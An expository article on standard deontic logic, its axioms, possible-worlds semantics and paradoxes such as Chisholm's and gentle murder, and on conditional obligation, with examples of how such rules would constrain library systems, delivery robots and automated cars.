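# Variations of standard deontic logic and their use in specifying rules for automated decision systems

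## What is standard deontic logic, and how can it constrain a machine?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. It deals with what can be inferred from rules, such as what else a library requires, allows or forbids if it requires borrowers to return books within three weeks. Philosophers built the first systems to clarify reasoning in ethics and law. Computer scientists took them up later because much software has to handle rules that people and programs can break.

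The library's rule is enough to introduce the notation. Let r stand for "the book is back within three weeks". Three operators can stand in front of such a sentence: O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that". The rule itself is Or. Only O needs to be basic, since the other two follow from it by definition:

- Pp means ¬O¬p: there is no obligation to the contrary.
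- Fp means O¬p: the opposite is obligatory.

So Or is equivalent to F¬r, a ban on the book not being back on time. Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Deontic Logic* (1951), described the obligatory as "that which we are not allowed not to do". He also distinguished the permitted from the indifferent. Smoking in a smoking compartment is indifferent because a passenger may smoke or refrain. Returning the book on time is permitted but not indifferent, because it is obligatory. In everyday English, "you may" tends to suggest a free choice, but P does not. P requires only that the act not be forbidden, so a library with no rule about reading in the bath permits it.

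### The axioms and what they commit one to

Standard deontic logic, SDL for short, is ordinary propositional logic plus the operator O and a few principles for it. Paul McNamara and Frederik Van De Putte set them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). All the tautologies of propositional logic count as axioms, and then come:

| Principle | Form |
| --- | --- |
| K | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) |
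| D | Op → ¬O¬p |
| Necessitation | if p is a theorem, Op is a theorem |
| Modus ponens | from p and p → q, infer q |

Modus ponens is the usual rule for "if… then" statements, whether or not they concern duty. Under K, if a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, its "then" part is too. Suppose the library requires that the book come back, and also requires that if the book comes back, the desk logs it. K then implies that the library requires the desk to log it.

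D means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. If one librarian demands that a book stay in the reading room and another demands that it leave, the two demands cannot both be obligations in SDL. Given D, every proposition is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden, or optional (neither). Some textbooks write D as ¬O⊥, where ⊥ is any contradiction. The two versions are equivalent in SDL because an obligation to p and an obligation to ¬p together imply an obligation to do both. They are not equivalent in weaker systems that block this inference.

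Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, including "the book is back in time or it isn't". Nobody can violate such an obligation, but because the rule always generates some, SDL cannot describe a situation with no obligations at all, such as the universe before any rational agent existed. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits. They keep it because it makes SDL a "normal" modal logic, one of a family that includes the logics of necessity and possibility and whose mathematics is well understood. In that family, SDL is called KD.

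Necessitation and K together imply that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Logicians call this principle inheritance. If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a theorem, so O(p → q) is a theorem by necessitation, and Op → Oq is a theorem by K. SDL gets several ordinary rules wrong because of inheritance.

SDL deliberately omits a principle found in the logic of necessity, that whatever is necessary is true. The counterpart for duty, Op → p, would mean that every obligation gets fulfilled, but library borrowers sometimes return books late. SDL also omits the corresponding principle for permission, p → Pp, which would make everything that happens permissible.

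### Acceptable worlds

The axioms determine which formulas can be derived. The semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, to define when a formula is true. A relation called accessibility links each world to the worlds that are acceptable from it, meaning those where everything obligatory at the first world holds. Op is true at a world when p is true in every world acceptable from it, and Pp is true when p is true in at least one. The relation only has to be serial, which means that every world has at least one world acceptable from it.

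Here is a model with three worlds. Let c stand for "the borrower hands the book in at the counter", as opposed to dropping it in the returns box.

| World | r (back in time) | c (at the counter) | Worlds acceptable from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | false | false | w2, w3 |
| w2 | true | true | w2, w3 |
| w3 | true | false | w2, w3 |

If w1 is the actual world, Or is true there because r is true in both acceptable worlds, w2 and w3. At w1 itself, r is false, so the book is late, but the obligation still stands. A violation is a world where Op and ¬p are both true, which is not a contradiction. Oc is false at w1 because c is false in w3, where the borrower used the box. O¬c is also false because c is true in w2, so using the counter is optional.

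The model also shows why seriality is needed. If we delete the two arrows leading out of w1, no world is acceptable from it. Every sentence then counts as true in every acceptable world, because there is no acceptable world where it is false. Or and O¬r are therefore both true at w1, and axiom D fails. Restoring one arrow makes one of these formulas false, since r cannot be both true and false in the world the arrow leads to.

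Adding a fourth world, w0, from which only w1 is acceptable, gives a less expected result. At w1 the book ought to be back but is not, so at w0 the formula O(Or → r), "it ought to be that if the book ought to be back, it is back", is false. The principle that obligations ought to be fulfilled is therefore not a theorem of SDL. McNamara and Van De Putte show in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that getting it requires a further condition, that every acceptable world be acceptable from its own standpoint, which w1 is not.

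These models have no degrees of acceptability. A world where the book is one day late and a world where the borrower has burned it are both unacceptable, and SDL provides no way to rank the first above the second. We can define the acceptable worlds as the best worlds in a ranking. This doesn't change SDL, which uses only the top rank, but later systems also use the lower ranks.

### Mally's collapse and von Wright's acts

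Islamic thinkers compared duty to necessity as early as the tenth century, and European thinkers did so before the fourteenth. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally developed the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926, but it had an instructive flaw.

Mally wrote !A for "A ought to be the case" and took "A requires B" to mean A → !B. His first law was that if A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C. Mally's "implies" was the ordinary → of propositional logic, so B → C is true whenever C is true, whatever B is. If A is true, then any obligatory B implies A, and by the first law A is obligatory too. Another of Mally's laws guaranteed that something is obligatory, so whatever is the case ought to be the case. The converse, that whatever ought to be the case is the case, follows in much the same way. If A were obligatory but false, it would imply everything, including what is unconditionally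 forbidden. The first law would then make the forbidden obligatory, which Mally's fifth law excludes.

Karl Menger published the result, A ↔ !A, in 1939. It means that one can insert or erase the sign for "ought" anywhere in a formula without changing anything, and almost every later logician has treated it as fatal. (Mally had noticed some of the strange consequences and thought he could defend them.)

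*Mally's Deontic Logic*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Gert-Jan Lokhorst, Stefania Centrone and Pierluigi Minari, illustrates the flaw in Mally's first law with a thief. He ought to go to jail, but he is so ill that jail will in fact kill him, so this law implies that he ought to die. The entry describes a small repair that lets obligations pass only along provable implications, not those that merely happen to hold, and adjusts the definition of "requires". The result is KD with one harmless extra axiom. SDL's inheritance principle is thus Mally's first law restricted to provable implications.

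Von Wright's 1951 system avoided the collapse, but it was not yet SDL. Its operators applied to acts, such as smoking or returning, rather than sentences, and he rejected necessitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, the system could not express the standard formula for a violation, Op together with ¬p, which would be a serious gap for anyone who wants to monitor a machine. Within a few years other logicians had moved to propositions, and von Wright followed. *How deontic logic ought to be* (Goranko, 2020) describes this as a shift from what one ought to do to what ought to be. After the shift, the formulas no longer identified who had the duty. The formula Or is satisfied when the book is back, whether the borrower or someone else returned it.

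### Norms, and statements that there are norms

An older doubt is whether a logic of obligation can exist at all. The inference "Return every overdue book; this book is overdue; therefore, return this book" seems valid. But its first and last lines are commands, which are neither true nor false, and a valid argument is usually defined as one in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Norms therefore seem unfit for logic, yet people plainly reason with them. Jørgen Jørgensen raised this puzzle in 1937, and Alf Ross named it Jørgensen's dilemma in 1944 (Sievers 2016).

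The most common solution is to distinguish a norm from a statement that a norm exists. A traffic officer who says "You may park here for one hour" grants the permission, while a passer-by who has read the sign and says the same thing only reports it. The passer-by's statement is true or false, so logic can deal with it in the normal way. On this view, Or is a statement that the rules in force require r, not the library's rule itself.

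The distinction solves only part of the problem. Suppose the regulations require p in one paragraph and q in another. In SDL, it always follows from K and necessitation that they require p and q together, but the regulations themselves may not settle whether they do. For this reason, some logicians start from an explicit list of rules and study how obligations follow from it, without asking whether the rules themselves are true.

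This distinction matters in practice for a machine, because an O-formula in its program normally reports a rule, as the passer-by does. When the library extends its loans to four weeks, the old formula becomes false, although the program is as consistent as before. A machine can therefore go wrong by breaching a rule that its programmers recorded correctly, or by following a rule that is no longer in force. Inspecting the logic alone will reveal only the first kind of error.

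### Hard constraints and obligations

Some requirements on a machine are not obligations in this sense. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, start from the databases that organisations keep about their employees, customers or books. Some conditions on such data are hard constraints. For example, a person's age never goes down, and no employee has a temporary and a permanent contract with the same employer at the same time. Records that violate these constraints are wrong, and the designer should build the system so that it cannot store them.

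Other similar-looking conditions can be violated even when the records are accurate. Examples are that salaries never fall, that a bank balance stays above zero, and that a borrowed book is returned within three weeks. If a designer made the three-week limit a hard constraint in the library's database, the database could not represent a late book, although the library bought it partly to keep track of late books. Meyer and his co-authors call such conditions soft constraints and express them in deontic logic.

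In the three-world example above, a hard constraint on r removes w1 from the model, whereas the obligation Or keeps w1 and only rules out arrows pointing to it.

Keeping w1 has a further advantage: one can write rules about what happens there. The library example of Meyer and colleagues has two clauses, which in slightly simplified notation are:

- [borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b) within 3 weeks)
- V → O(pay(p, $2))

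The square brackets mean "after p borrows b", so the first clause creates the obligation at the moment of the loan. V is a special sentence that becomes true when p has failed to return b in time, and the second clause attaches a two-dollar fine to it. Without the second clause, the specification would not cover what happens when a book is late. Libraries, airlines and power stations need clauses of this kind because their rules cover faults and breaches as well as normal operation. Plain SDL handles obligations that arise from the breach of other obligations badly, and Meyer and colleagues use a richer logic with operators for actions.

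The choice between the two kinds of condition depends largely on whether the library controls the behaviour in question. It can only impose obligations on its borrowers, because it does not control them, but it can program its own software so that the lending desk cannot issue a reference book. Conditions on the software can also be treated as obligations. Meyer and colleagues mention a proposal to read every integrity constraint on a database as something that ideally holds, so that the designer can specify a repair if it is violated.

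### Three uses of a formula

A formula such as `Or` affects a machine only when somebody connects it to the machine's design or operation. They can do this in three places, and the logic must meet different requirements in each.

Engineers can use the formula to check a specification before the program runs. They derive its consequences, by hand or with a theorem prover, and compare them with what they know of the world. The two library clauses imply, for example, that a borrower who spent the third week in hospital owes two dollars. If the librarian objects, the rule needs an exception, and the problem is easier to fix at this stage. Engineers can also try to prove that the program behaves as specified, for instance that it issues a fine in every state where V is true. Such a proof covers only the machine's part of the rule, not whether borrowers return books on time, and it is only as reliable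 as its model of the machine and its surroundings.

The second place to apply the formulas is at run time, when a separate component intercepts each action the machine is about to take, predicts the resulting state, and tests that state against the formulas. It then lets the action through, replaces it, or records a breach. If an automated library desk is about to lend a book to somebody with an unpaid fine, which the rules forbid, a component that blocks the loan in effect turns the desk's obligation into a hard constraint, as far as its predictions are right. Axiom D guarantees that some acceptable world exists, but not that any action now open to the machine leads to one. A desk that has promised its only copy of a book to two readers for the same afternoon cannot keep both promises. If the component can only block actions, it will block everything, including the less bad of the two options.

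The third use is in training a system that tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Its designers can evaluate the formula on each trial run and subtract a penalty from the reward if the run violates it. This requires no prediction of consequences, since the run has already happened. After training, no component needs to check actions before the system takes them, but nothing then prevents a violation either. Using a penalty also removes a distinction that the logic makes. In the logic, a borrower who keeps the book and pays the fine has still violated Or, and the fine is a second obligation, even though some borrowers regard two dollars as a fair price for another month with the book. A reward total merges the violation and the fine into one number, so if the benefit of keeping the book is larger than the penalty, training will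 favour keeping it.

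## Which ordinary rules does the standard system misrepresent?

The library's two-dollar fine falls due only after a borrower has broken another rule, the one about returning books within three weeks. Logicians call a rule of this kind a contrary-to-duty obligation. The duty to apologise for a broken promise is another. Besides mishandling such rules, SDL goes wrong on some that have nothing to do with breaches, because of inheritance, the step from an obligation to whatever follows from it. (Many logicians call it closure under consequence.)

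### Jones and his neighbours

Roderick Chisholm set out the best-known example in 1963, in four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

A translation of the sentences into a formal language must be consistent, because the situation they describe is possible. Its formulas must also be independent, meaning that none follows from the rest, because each sentence adds information. For example, we can know that Jones stayed at home without knowing whether he should have called ahead if he had gone.

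Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation fails the consistency test:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Og | premise |
| 2 | O(g → t) | premise |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | premise |
| 4 | ¬g | premise |
| 5 | Og → Ot | line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | Ot | lines 1 and 5, modus ponens |
| 7 | O¬t | lines 3 and 4, modus ponens |
| 8 | ¬O¬t | line 6 and axiom D |

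Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other.

A hospital delivery robot could be in the same position as Jones. It ought to bring medicine to a ward, and it ought to announce the delivery if it goes and not announce it if it doesn't. If the robot fails to go, a theorem prover working from these rules can prove both that it must announce the delivery and that it must not. In classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, so the prover can also prove unrelated obligations, such as that the robot must unlock the drugs cabinet.

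An engineer who tested the three rules without line 4 would have found them consistent. But the rules imply g, because adding ¬g produces the contradiction. A prover would therefore report that the robot always goes, as if its duty to deliver guaranteed that it would.

The problem seems to come from the position of O, which comes before the whole conditional in line 2 but is inside it in line 3. The obvious fix is to give both rules the same form, which some logicians require of any translation. The table shows the two ways to do this and, for completeness, the case where the two forms are swapped.

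| Rule if Jones goes | Rule if he does not | Defect | What follows for the robot that did not go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | contradiction | anything |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) already follows from Og | it ought to announce the delivery |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | g → Ot already follows from ¬g | it ought to go, and to go unannounced |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | both conditionals are redundant | nothing about announcing |

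With O in front of both conditionals, the rule for staying at home is redundant. If g is true, then ¬g is false, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true, so g → (¬g → ¬t) is a tautology. By inheritance, Og implies O(¬g → ¬t). The same reasoning shows that Og implies O(¬g → t), which looks like the opposite rule. Since Og implies both, neither can guide a robot that has not gone. Og and O(g → t) also still yield Ot, so the robot sends the ward a message about medicine that is not on its way.

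With O inside both conditionals, the translation is consistent, but the rule for going is redundant. By propositional logic alone, ¬g entails "if g, then Ot", just as it entails "if g, then the robot ought to ram the door". If an engineer deleted the rule about announcing deliveries, the prover would still derive it on every day that the robot stayed put.

Rearranging the formulas does not help. In possible-worlds semantics, Og means that Jones goes in every acceptable world. Any other O-formula describes those same worlds, and he stays at home in none of them. SDL therefore cannot pick out the better ways of staying at home, as the rule about not calling ahead is meant to do. Meyer and colleagues call Chisholm's the most severe of the paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nearly universal agreement, rare on this subject, that SDL cannot express the third sentence.

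### Keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it

The translation with O inside both conditionals is at least consistent, but under it the robot ought to go and ought to go unannounced. This is an instance of a more general problem, which Prakken and Sergot (1996) named the pragmatic oddity in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates it with a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see this friend on Saturdays. If you don't turn up on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday. You don't turn up.

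Let w stand for "you keep your word" and a for "you apologise for not keeping it". The formulas are Ow, ¬w → Oa and ¬w. The last two imply Oa, and SDL combines any two obligations into one, so it follows that O(w ∧ a), meaning you ought to keep your word and apologise for not keeping it. This derivation does not use axiom D, so dropping the axiom would not block it.

The library's rules, written in plain SDL, also imply that a borrower with a late book ought both to return it on time and to pay the fine for returning it late. Data-protection law has the same structure, since a firm must process personal data lawfully and must erase data it has processed unlawfully.

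A defender of SDL can reply that O(w ∧ a) only combines two true statements, namely that you ought to have kept your promise and that you ought to apologise. This is a fair answer for a program that only records which duties people have met, but not for one that uses the formula to choose actions. O(w ∧ a) is true only if you keep the promise and apologise in every acceptable world, so a scheduling assistant designed to reach an acceptable world will plan both. If it predicts on Monday that its owner will miss Friday's appointment, it may keep the appointment in the diary and also draft an apology for missing it.

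A more exact translation produces a contradiction. Suppose the programmer defines a so that an apology requires a broken promise. Then a → ¬w is a logical truth, so Oa implies O¬w by inheritance, which means that you ought to break your promise. Under D, this contradicts Ow, which still holds. The formulas that produce the oddity are therefore consistent only if they leave out the connection between the apology and the broken promise.

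Some logicians attribute the problem to the conditional, so they replace → with a stronger one and keep O unchanged. This removes the redundancy in Chisholm's set, because a stronger conditional is not true merely because its "if" part is false. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pragmatic oddity remains in several systems of this kind. Ow and Oa are both still derivable in these systems, and O still combines them into a single obligation.

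### Posting a letter or burning it

Inheritance also causes trouble when nobody has broken a rule. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave a simple example in 1941. Let m stand for "the letter is mailed" and b for "the letter is burned". Since m → (m ∨ b) is a tautology, Om implies O(m ∨ b). An obligation to mail the letter thus implies a second obligation, to mail it or burn it, and burning the letter fulfils that second obligation.

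The standard defence is that the conclusion is true but misleading. Hector-Neri Castañeda argues that nobody who knows that the letter must be mailed would say only that it must be mailed or burned. R. M. Hare made a similar point about factual statements. "He has posted the letter or burnt it" follows from "He has posted the letter", yet anybody who says the former suggests that they don't know which he did. Logicians still accept the inference despite that misleading suggestion.

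Ross (1968) argues in *Directives and Norms* that "you must do p or q" does not follow from "you must do p", whatever the speaker knows. In his example, a factory tells its night watchman to close the gate or turn the dog loose. This instruction gives the watchman a choice, which a plain duty to close the gate would take away, so Ross considers the two requirements incompatible.

Ross is right about how people use such instructions, but SDL's formula does not have that meaning. O(m ∨ b) is true if every acceptable world contains a mailed letter or a burned one, and it offers no choice between them. Om also remains true, so burning the letter instead of mailing it is still a violation. If O¬b is also a rule, then O(m ∨ b) and O¬b together imply Om. The defence therefore succeeds for a monitor that tests each action against every obligation, because the monitor will never accept burning the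 letter just because it satisfies the derived obligation.

It fails if the derived formula becomes separated from the one it came from. Suppose a planning program derives O(m ∨ b), the obligation to mail the letter or burn it, and passes only that to the robot that handles the post. The robot can reach one of its goals by burning the letter, and it has no record of the original obligation to mail it. A similar problem arises in training if the designers add to the reward for each obligation fulfilled, including derived ones. Burning the letter then earns one point for fulfilling O(m ∨ b), although mailing it would have earned two, one for each obligation.

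Persson (2008), in *Alf Ross’ paradox*, discusses a principle that creates a further risk. Under this principle, if you ought to do one thing or another, and you don't do the first, you ought to do the second. This sounds sensible for the watchman, since the dog should be loose if the gate stays open. SDL does not contain the principle, but a programmer could easily add it as a fallback rule. Together with inheritance, it implies that anyone who fails to mail the letter ought to burn it. Persson (2009), in *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross’ paradox*, allows the step only if "or" is read to mean that neither option ranks above the other and both rank above everything else. The watchman's instruction fits that reading, but O(m ∨ b), derived from Om, does not.

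Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox, from 1958, works the same way with "and" in place of "or". Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If we write this as O(h ∧ r), where h is the help and r is the robbery, inheritance yields O(r), which says that Smith ought to have been robbed. A firefighting robot with the rule "it ought to be that there is a fire in the kitchen and the robot sprays it" would likewise derive that there ought to be a fire in the kitchen.

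Here a better translation solves the problem. The robbery is a fact about the situation, not part of Jones's duty, so it belongs outside the obligation operator, as in r → Oh. Many philosophers accept a solution like this, but it works only if we can describe the help without implying the robbery.

### Gentle murder

In 1984, James Forrester described a case where this separation is much harder. Smith ought not to kill Jones. If Smith does kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently. Smith kills Jones. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones" and e for "Smith kills Jones gently".

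| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O¬k | premise |
| 2 | k → Oe | premise |
| 3 | k | premise |
| 4 | Oe | lines 2 and 3, modus ponens |
| 5 | e → k | a gentle killing is a killing |
| 6 | Oe → Ok | line 5 and inheritance |
| 7 | Ok | lines 4 and 6, modus ponens |
| 8 | ¬O¬k | line 7 and axiom D |

Line 8 contradicts line 1, but line 7 would be unacceptable even without the contradiction. It gives Smith an obligation to kill Jones because he does kill him and the rules require him to do it gently. Rules for machines often combine a ban with a rule that limits the damage if the ban is broken. The rules for an automated car might forbid it to cross a solid line and add that if it does cross one, it must cross slowly. As soon as the car starts to cross, a program reasoning in SDL would conclude that the car ought to be crossing.

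Forrester's version began from O(k → e), with O in front of the conditional. To get from there to line 2, Forrester used the principle O(p → q) → (p → Oq), which Joaquin (2023) lists as standard when reconstructing the argument in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. SDL does not include this principle, and adding it would mean that no obligation could go unfulfilled. Suppose Op is true and p is false. By inheritance, Op implies O(¬p → ⊥), and the added principle turns this into ¬p → O⊥. Since p is false, O⊥ follows, which D rules out.

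Without the principle, O(k → e) leads to no contradiction, but it is as redundant as the corresponding formula about Jones staying at home, because it already follows from O¬k. O(k → ¬e), a rule that any killing must be violent, also follows from O¬k.

One reply to Forrester reuses the solution to the Good Samaritan. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, describe a version inspired by Castañeda in which only the gentleness is obligatory: there is a killing, and it ought to be gentle. This is a natural reading of the English, but SDL cannot express it, because its letters stand for whole sentences and cannot separate an event from its manner. Even a richer notation would leave a problem as long as O keeps its meaning. The gentleness is obligatory only if the killing is gentle in every acceptable world, but because of O¬k those worlds contain no killing. If "the killing is gentle" counts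 as true where there is no killing, so does "the killing is violent", which makes violence obligatory too.

Joaquin argues that the puzzle is ill-formulated. On this account, O should apply to imperatives such as "stop", since a fact cannot be obligatory, and no rule leads from the factual statement that gentle killing is killing to a duty to kill. But this doesn't defend SDL, because it gives up SDL's assumption that O applies to propositions. It also may not remove the puzzle. Joaquin builds on Castañeda's theory, in which "go and clean your room" entails "clean your room". If "kill Jones and do it gently" entails "kill Jones" in the same way, the unwanted duty to kill Jones still follows.

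Forrester himself suspected that inheritance was at fault. Logicians have built systems without it, and giving it up would block line 6 and Ross's inference, but it would also block many inferences we want. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, point out that anyone told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. Likewise, a car that must not enter a cycle lane must not enter one at low speed, and no programmer could list every such case separately. Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross igen*, remarks that not much is left of von Wright's 1951 logic without inheritance. Removing it also would not resolve the contradiction in Chisholm's sentences, whose derivation uses only K, D and modus ponens.

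Prakken and Sergot instead trace the problem to SDL's lack of degrees of acceptability. "If you kill, kill gently" means that a world with a gentle killing is less bad than one with a violent killing, though both fall short. SDL cannot express that comparison. The usual remedy is a two-place operator, defined by ranking these worlds and selecting the best of those where the killing happens.

The killing and its gentleness happen at the same moment, so changes over time do not explain the puzzle away, as they might if it involved a promise for Friday and an apology on Saturday. The puzzle is not limited to actions either. Prakken and Sergot give the example of a holiday cottage under whose regulations there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. In SDL, an owner who puts up a fence becomes obliged to have one.

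### Can SDL's defenders live with the results?

Two other responses to the contradiction keep SDL's operator and inheritance. One is to accept the conflict. People do face duties that clash, so perhaps the robot ought to announce the delivery and also ought not to. Dropping D removes the formal contradiction, but O still combines obligations, so Ot and O¬t yield O(t ∧ ¬t). Everything follows from t ∧ ¬t, so inheritance makes everything obligatory, a result called deontic explosion. The robot again has a duty to unlock the drugs cabinet and another duty not to. Chisholm's sentences also don't describe a dilemma, because a robot that isn't going should send no message.

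Another approach cancels the original duty once somebody breaks it. When the fence goes up, the program deletes the ban on fences and applies only the rule about white paint. The prover then finds no contradiction, but it also finds no violation. Prakken and Sergot object that an owner with a white fence has obeyed the paint rule but is still breaking the ban and owes any fine for it. If the regulations also allow fences at cottages by the sea, an owner there has broken no rule, because the exception sets the ban aside. A program that treats breaches like exceptions can't distinguish this owner from the one who broke the ban.

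One could also deny that Chisholm's four sentences are consistent and independent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who talk about what to do after a breach may sometimes contradict themselves, but that there is no reason to think they always do. Rule-writers could hardly accept that they always do, since every law that sets both a duty and a penalty for breaching it would then be contradictory.

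SDL remains usable where nobody breaks the rules in question, for instance because another component blocks every forbidden action. The formulas for what to do after a breach are then needed only if the block fails.

Specialists have known these results for decades, but they doubt that the results have reached machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that behave ethically. In the preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the proceedings of the 2023 DEON conference on deontic logic, the editors Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) complain that problems such as the deontic paradoxes and conflicting norms "seem to have been overlooked in the machine ethics literature". They think these problems bear on whether truly autonomous ethical machines are possible at all. They do not name the works they have in mind, so the remark is weak evidence about how common the mistake is. Designers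 can at least test their own systems easily, in whatever notation they use, by entering Chisholm's four sentences and asking whether Jones should call ahead.

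## How does conditional obligation work?

No arrangement of O and the ordinary "if… then" captures Chisholm's four sentences, because SDL cannot rank the worlds where Jones stays at home. The usual remedy is a new two-place operator, O(B/A), which means "B is obligatory given A". It is primitive, so it is not defined in terms of O and →. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, traces the operator's semantics to Sven Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969. Hansson ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(B/A) is true when B is true in all the best worlds where A is true.

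Lewis (1974), in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic*, opens with the example of a robbery. The robbery ought not to happen, so a robbery followed by somebody helping the victim ought not to happen either. But the robbery rules out the best worlds, and in the best worlds that remain, somebody helps the victim. So, given the robbery, somebody ought to help.

The one-place operator is a special case of the conditional one, with OB short for O(B/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology. Since ⊤ is true in every world, OB is true when B is true in all the best worlds overall. P(B/A), "B is permitted given A", is short for ¬O(¬B/A) and is true when B is true in at least one of the best A-worlds.

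### Jones in four worlds

Chisholm's sentences now become Og, O(t/g), O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g, where g is "Jones goes" and t is "Jones tells them he is coming". Parent's survey gives a typical ranking:

| Rank | World | Jones goes | Jones tells them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | w1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | w2 | yes | no |
| 3 | w3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | w4 | no | yes |

Og is true because Jones goes in w1, the best world overall. O(t/g) is true because he tells his neighbours in w1, the better of the two worlds where he goes (w1 and w2). O(¬t/¬g) is true because he doesn't tell them in w3, the better of the two worlds where he doesn't go (w3 and w4). The last sentence, ¬g, is true if the actual world is w3 or w4. All four sentences can therefore be true together, so the set is consistent.

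They are also independent. For each sentence, there is a case where it is false and the other three are true:

| False sentence | Ranking, best first | Actual world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Og | w3, w1, w2, w4 | w3 |
| O(t/g) | w2, w1, w3, w4 | w3 |
| O(¬t/¬g) | w1, w2, w4, w3 | w3 |
| ¬g | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w1 |

The two conditionals have the same form, too, as some logicians require.

The same method works for gentle murder. The rules are O¬k (Smith ought not to kill Jones) and O(e/k) (given that he does, he ought to kill him gently). Inheritance still holds when the condition stays the same, and a gentle killing is a killing, so O(k/k) follows (given that Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill Jones). This means only that the best worlds with a killing contain a killing, though it sounds terrible. It does not imply Ok, so it does not contradict O¬k. Logicians have long disagreed about whether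 formulas of the form O(A/A) belong in a logic of duty. Such formulas are at least harmless, since nobody can violate them while the condition holds, and a program that lists a machine's duties can leave them out.

The pragmatic oddity also disappears. The duty to apologise applies only given a broken promise, so it does not combine with the duty to keep the promise. Ross's paradox remains because the new operator preserves inheritance. An obligation to mail the letter still implies, under the same condition, an obligation to mail it or burn it.

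### Systems E, F and G

Lennart Åqvist reconstructed Hansson's three systems as E, F and G, in order of increasing strength. They also contain operators for necessity and possibility. □A means that A is true in every world, and ◇A means that A is true in at least one. The table gives the main axioms.

| System | Axiom | Form | In words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | COK | O(B → C/A) → (O(B/A) → O(C/A)) | SDL's axiom K, under a fixed condition |
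| E | Id | O(A/A) | every condition is obligatory given itself |
| E | Sh | O(C/A ∧ B) → O(B → C/A) | if C is obligatory given A and B, then "if B, then C" is obligatory given A |
| E | Ext | □(A ↔ B) → (O(C/A) ↔ O(C/B)) | conditions true in the same worlds give rise to the same obligations |
| E | Nec | □A → O(A/B) | whatever is true in every world is obligatory under any condition |
| E | Abs | O(B/A) → □O(B/A) | a conditional obligation that holds in one world holds in all |
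| F adds | D* | ◇A → (O(B/A) → P(B/A)) | under a possible condition, obligations do not conflict |
| G adds | Sp | (P(B/A) ∧ O(B → C/A)) → O(C/A ∧ B) | if B is permitted given A, and "if B, then C" is obligatory given A, then C is obligatory given A and B |

The axioms of E hold whatever the ranking is like, even if it goes round in circles. D* corresponds to the requirement that every possible condition has at least one best world. Sp corresponds to transitivity: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. (One definition of "best" also requires that any two worlds be comparable.)

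When the condition is ⊤, COK and D* become SDL's K and D, and Nec makes tautologies obligatory, as SDL's necessitation rule does. SDL's principles for unconditional obligations therefore hold in F.

Under Abs, nothing that happens in a world can change the ranking. Someone writing a rule that borrowing a book creates a duty to return it therefore has to put the loan in the condition. Parent mentions the alternative of letting the ranking vary from world to world, which Abs excludes.

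Sp is easier to understand in an equivalent form, rational monotony: (P(B/A) ∧ O(C/A)) → O(C/A ∧ B). Under this principle, doing something permitted leaves your other obligations in place. For example, if a borrower must return a book on time and may use the counter, they must still return it on time if they use the counter. A system between F and G has a weaker principle, cautious monotony (CM), under which doing something obligatory leaves your other obligations in place. CM corresponds to smoothness, the property that every A-world is either one of the best A-worlds or worse than one of them.

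### When no world is best

Suppose a car must not exceed the speed limit, but if it does, a smaller excess is always better than a larger one. Then there is no best world in which the car is speeding, because halving the excess always gives a better one. O(B/A) is defined as true when B holds in all the best A-worlds, so if A is "the car is speeding", O(B/A) is true for every B because there are no best A-worlds. The definition therefore implies that, given that the car is speeding, it ought to brake and also ought to accelerate to 200 km/h.

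F and G avoid this by excluding such rankings. Lewis rejected this exclusion, which is known as the limit assumption. Under his definition, O(B/A) is true if there are no A-worlds, or if A and B are both true in some world and "if A, then B" is true in every world at least as good as that one. Danielsson and Bas van Fraassen had proposed the same rule before him. The speeding car then ought to exceed the limit by less than 1 km/h, because its excess is below 1 km/h in every world at least as good as one where the excess is 0.5 km/h. It has no duty to accelerate to 200 km/h. But it also ought to exceed the limit by less than 0.1 km/h, less than 0.01 km/h, and so on. It can fulfil any finite number of these obligations while speeding, but not all of them.

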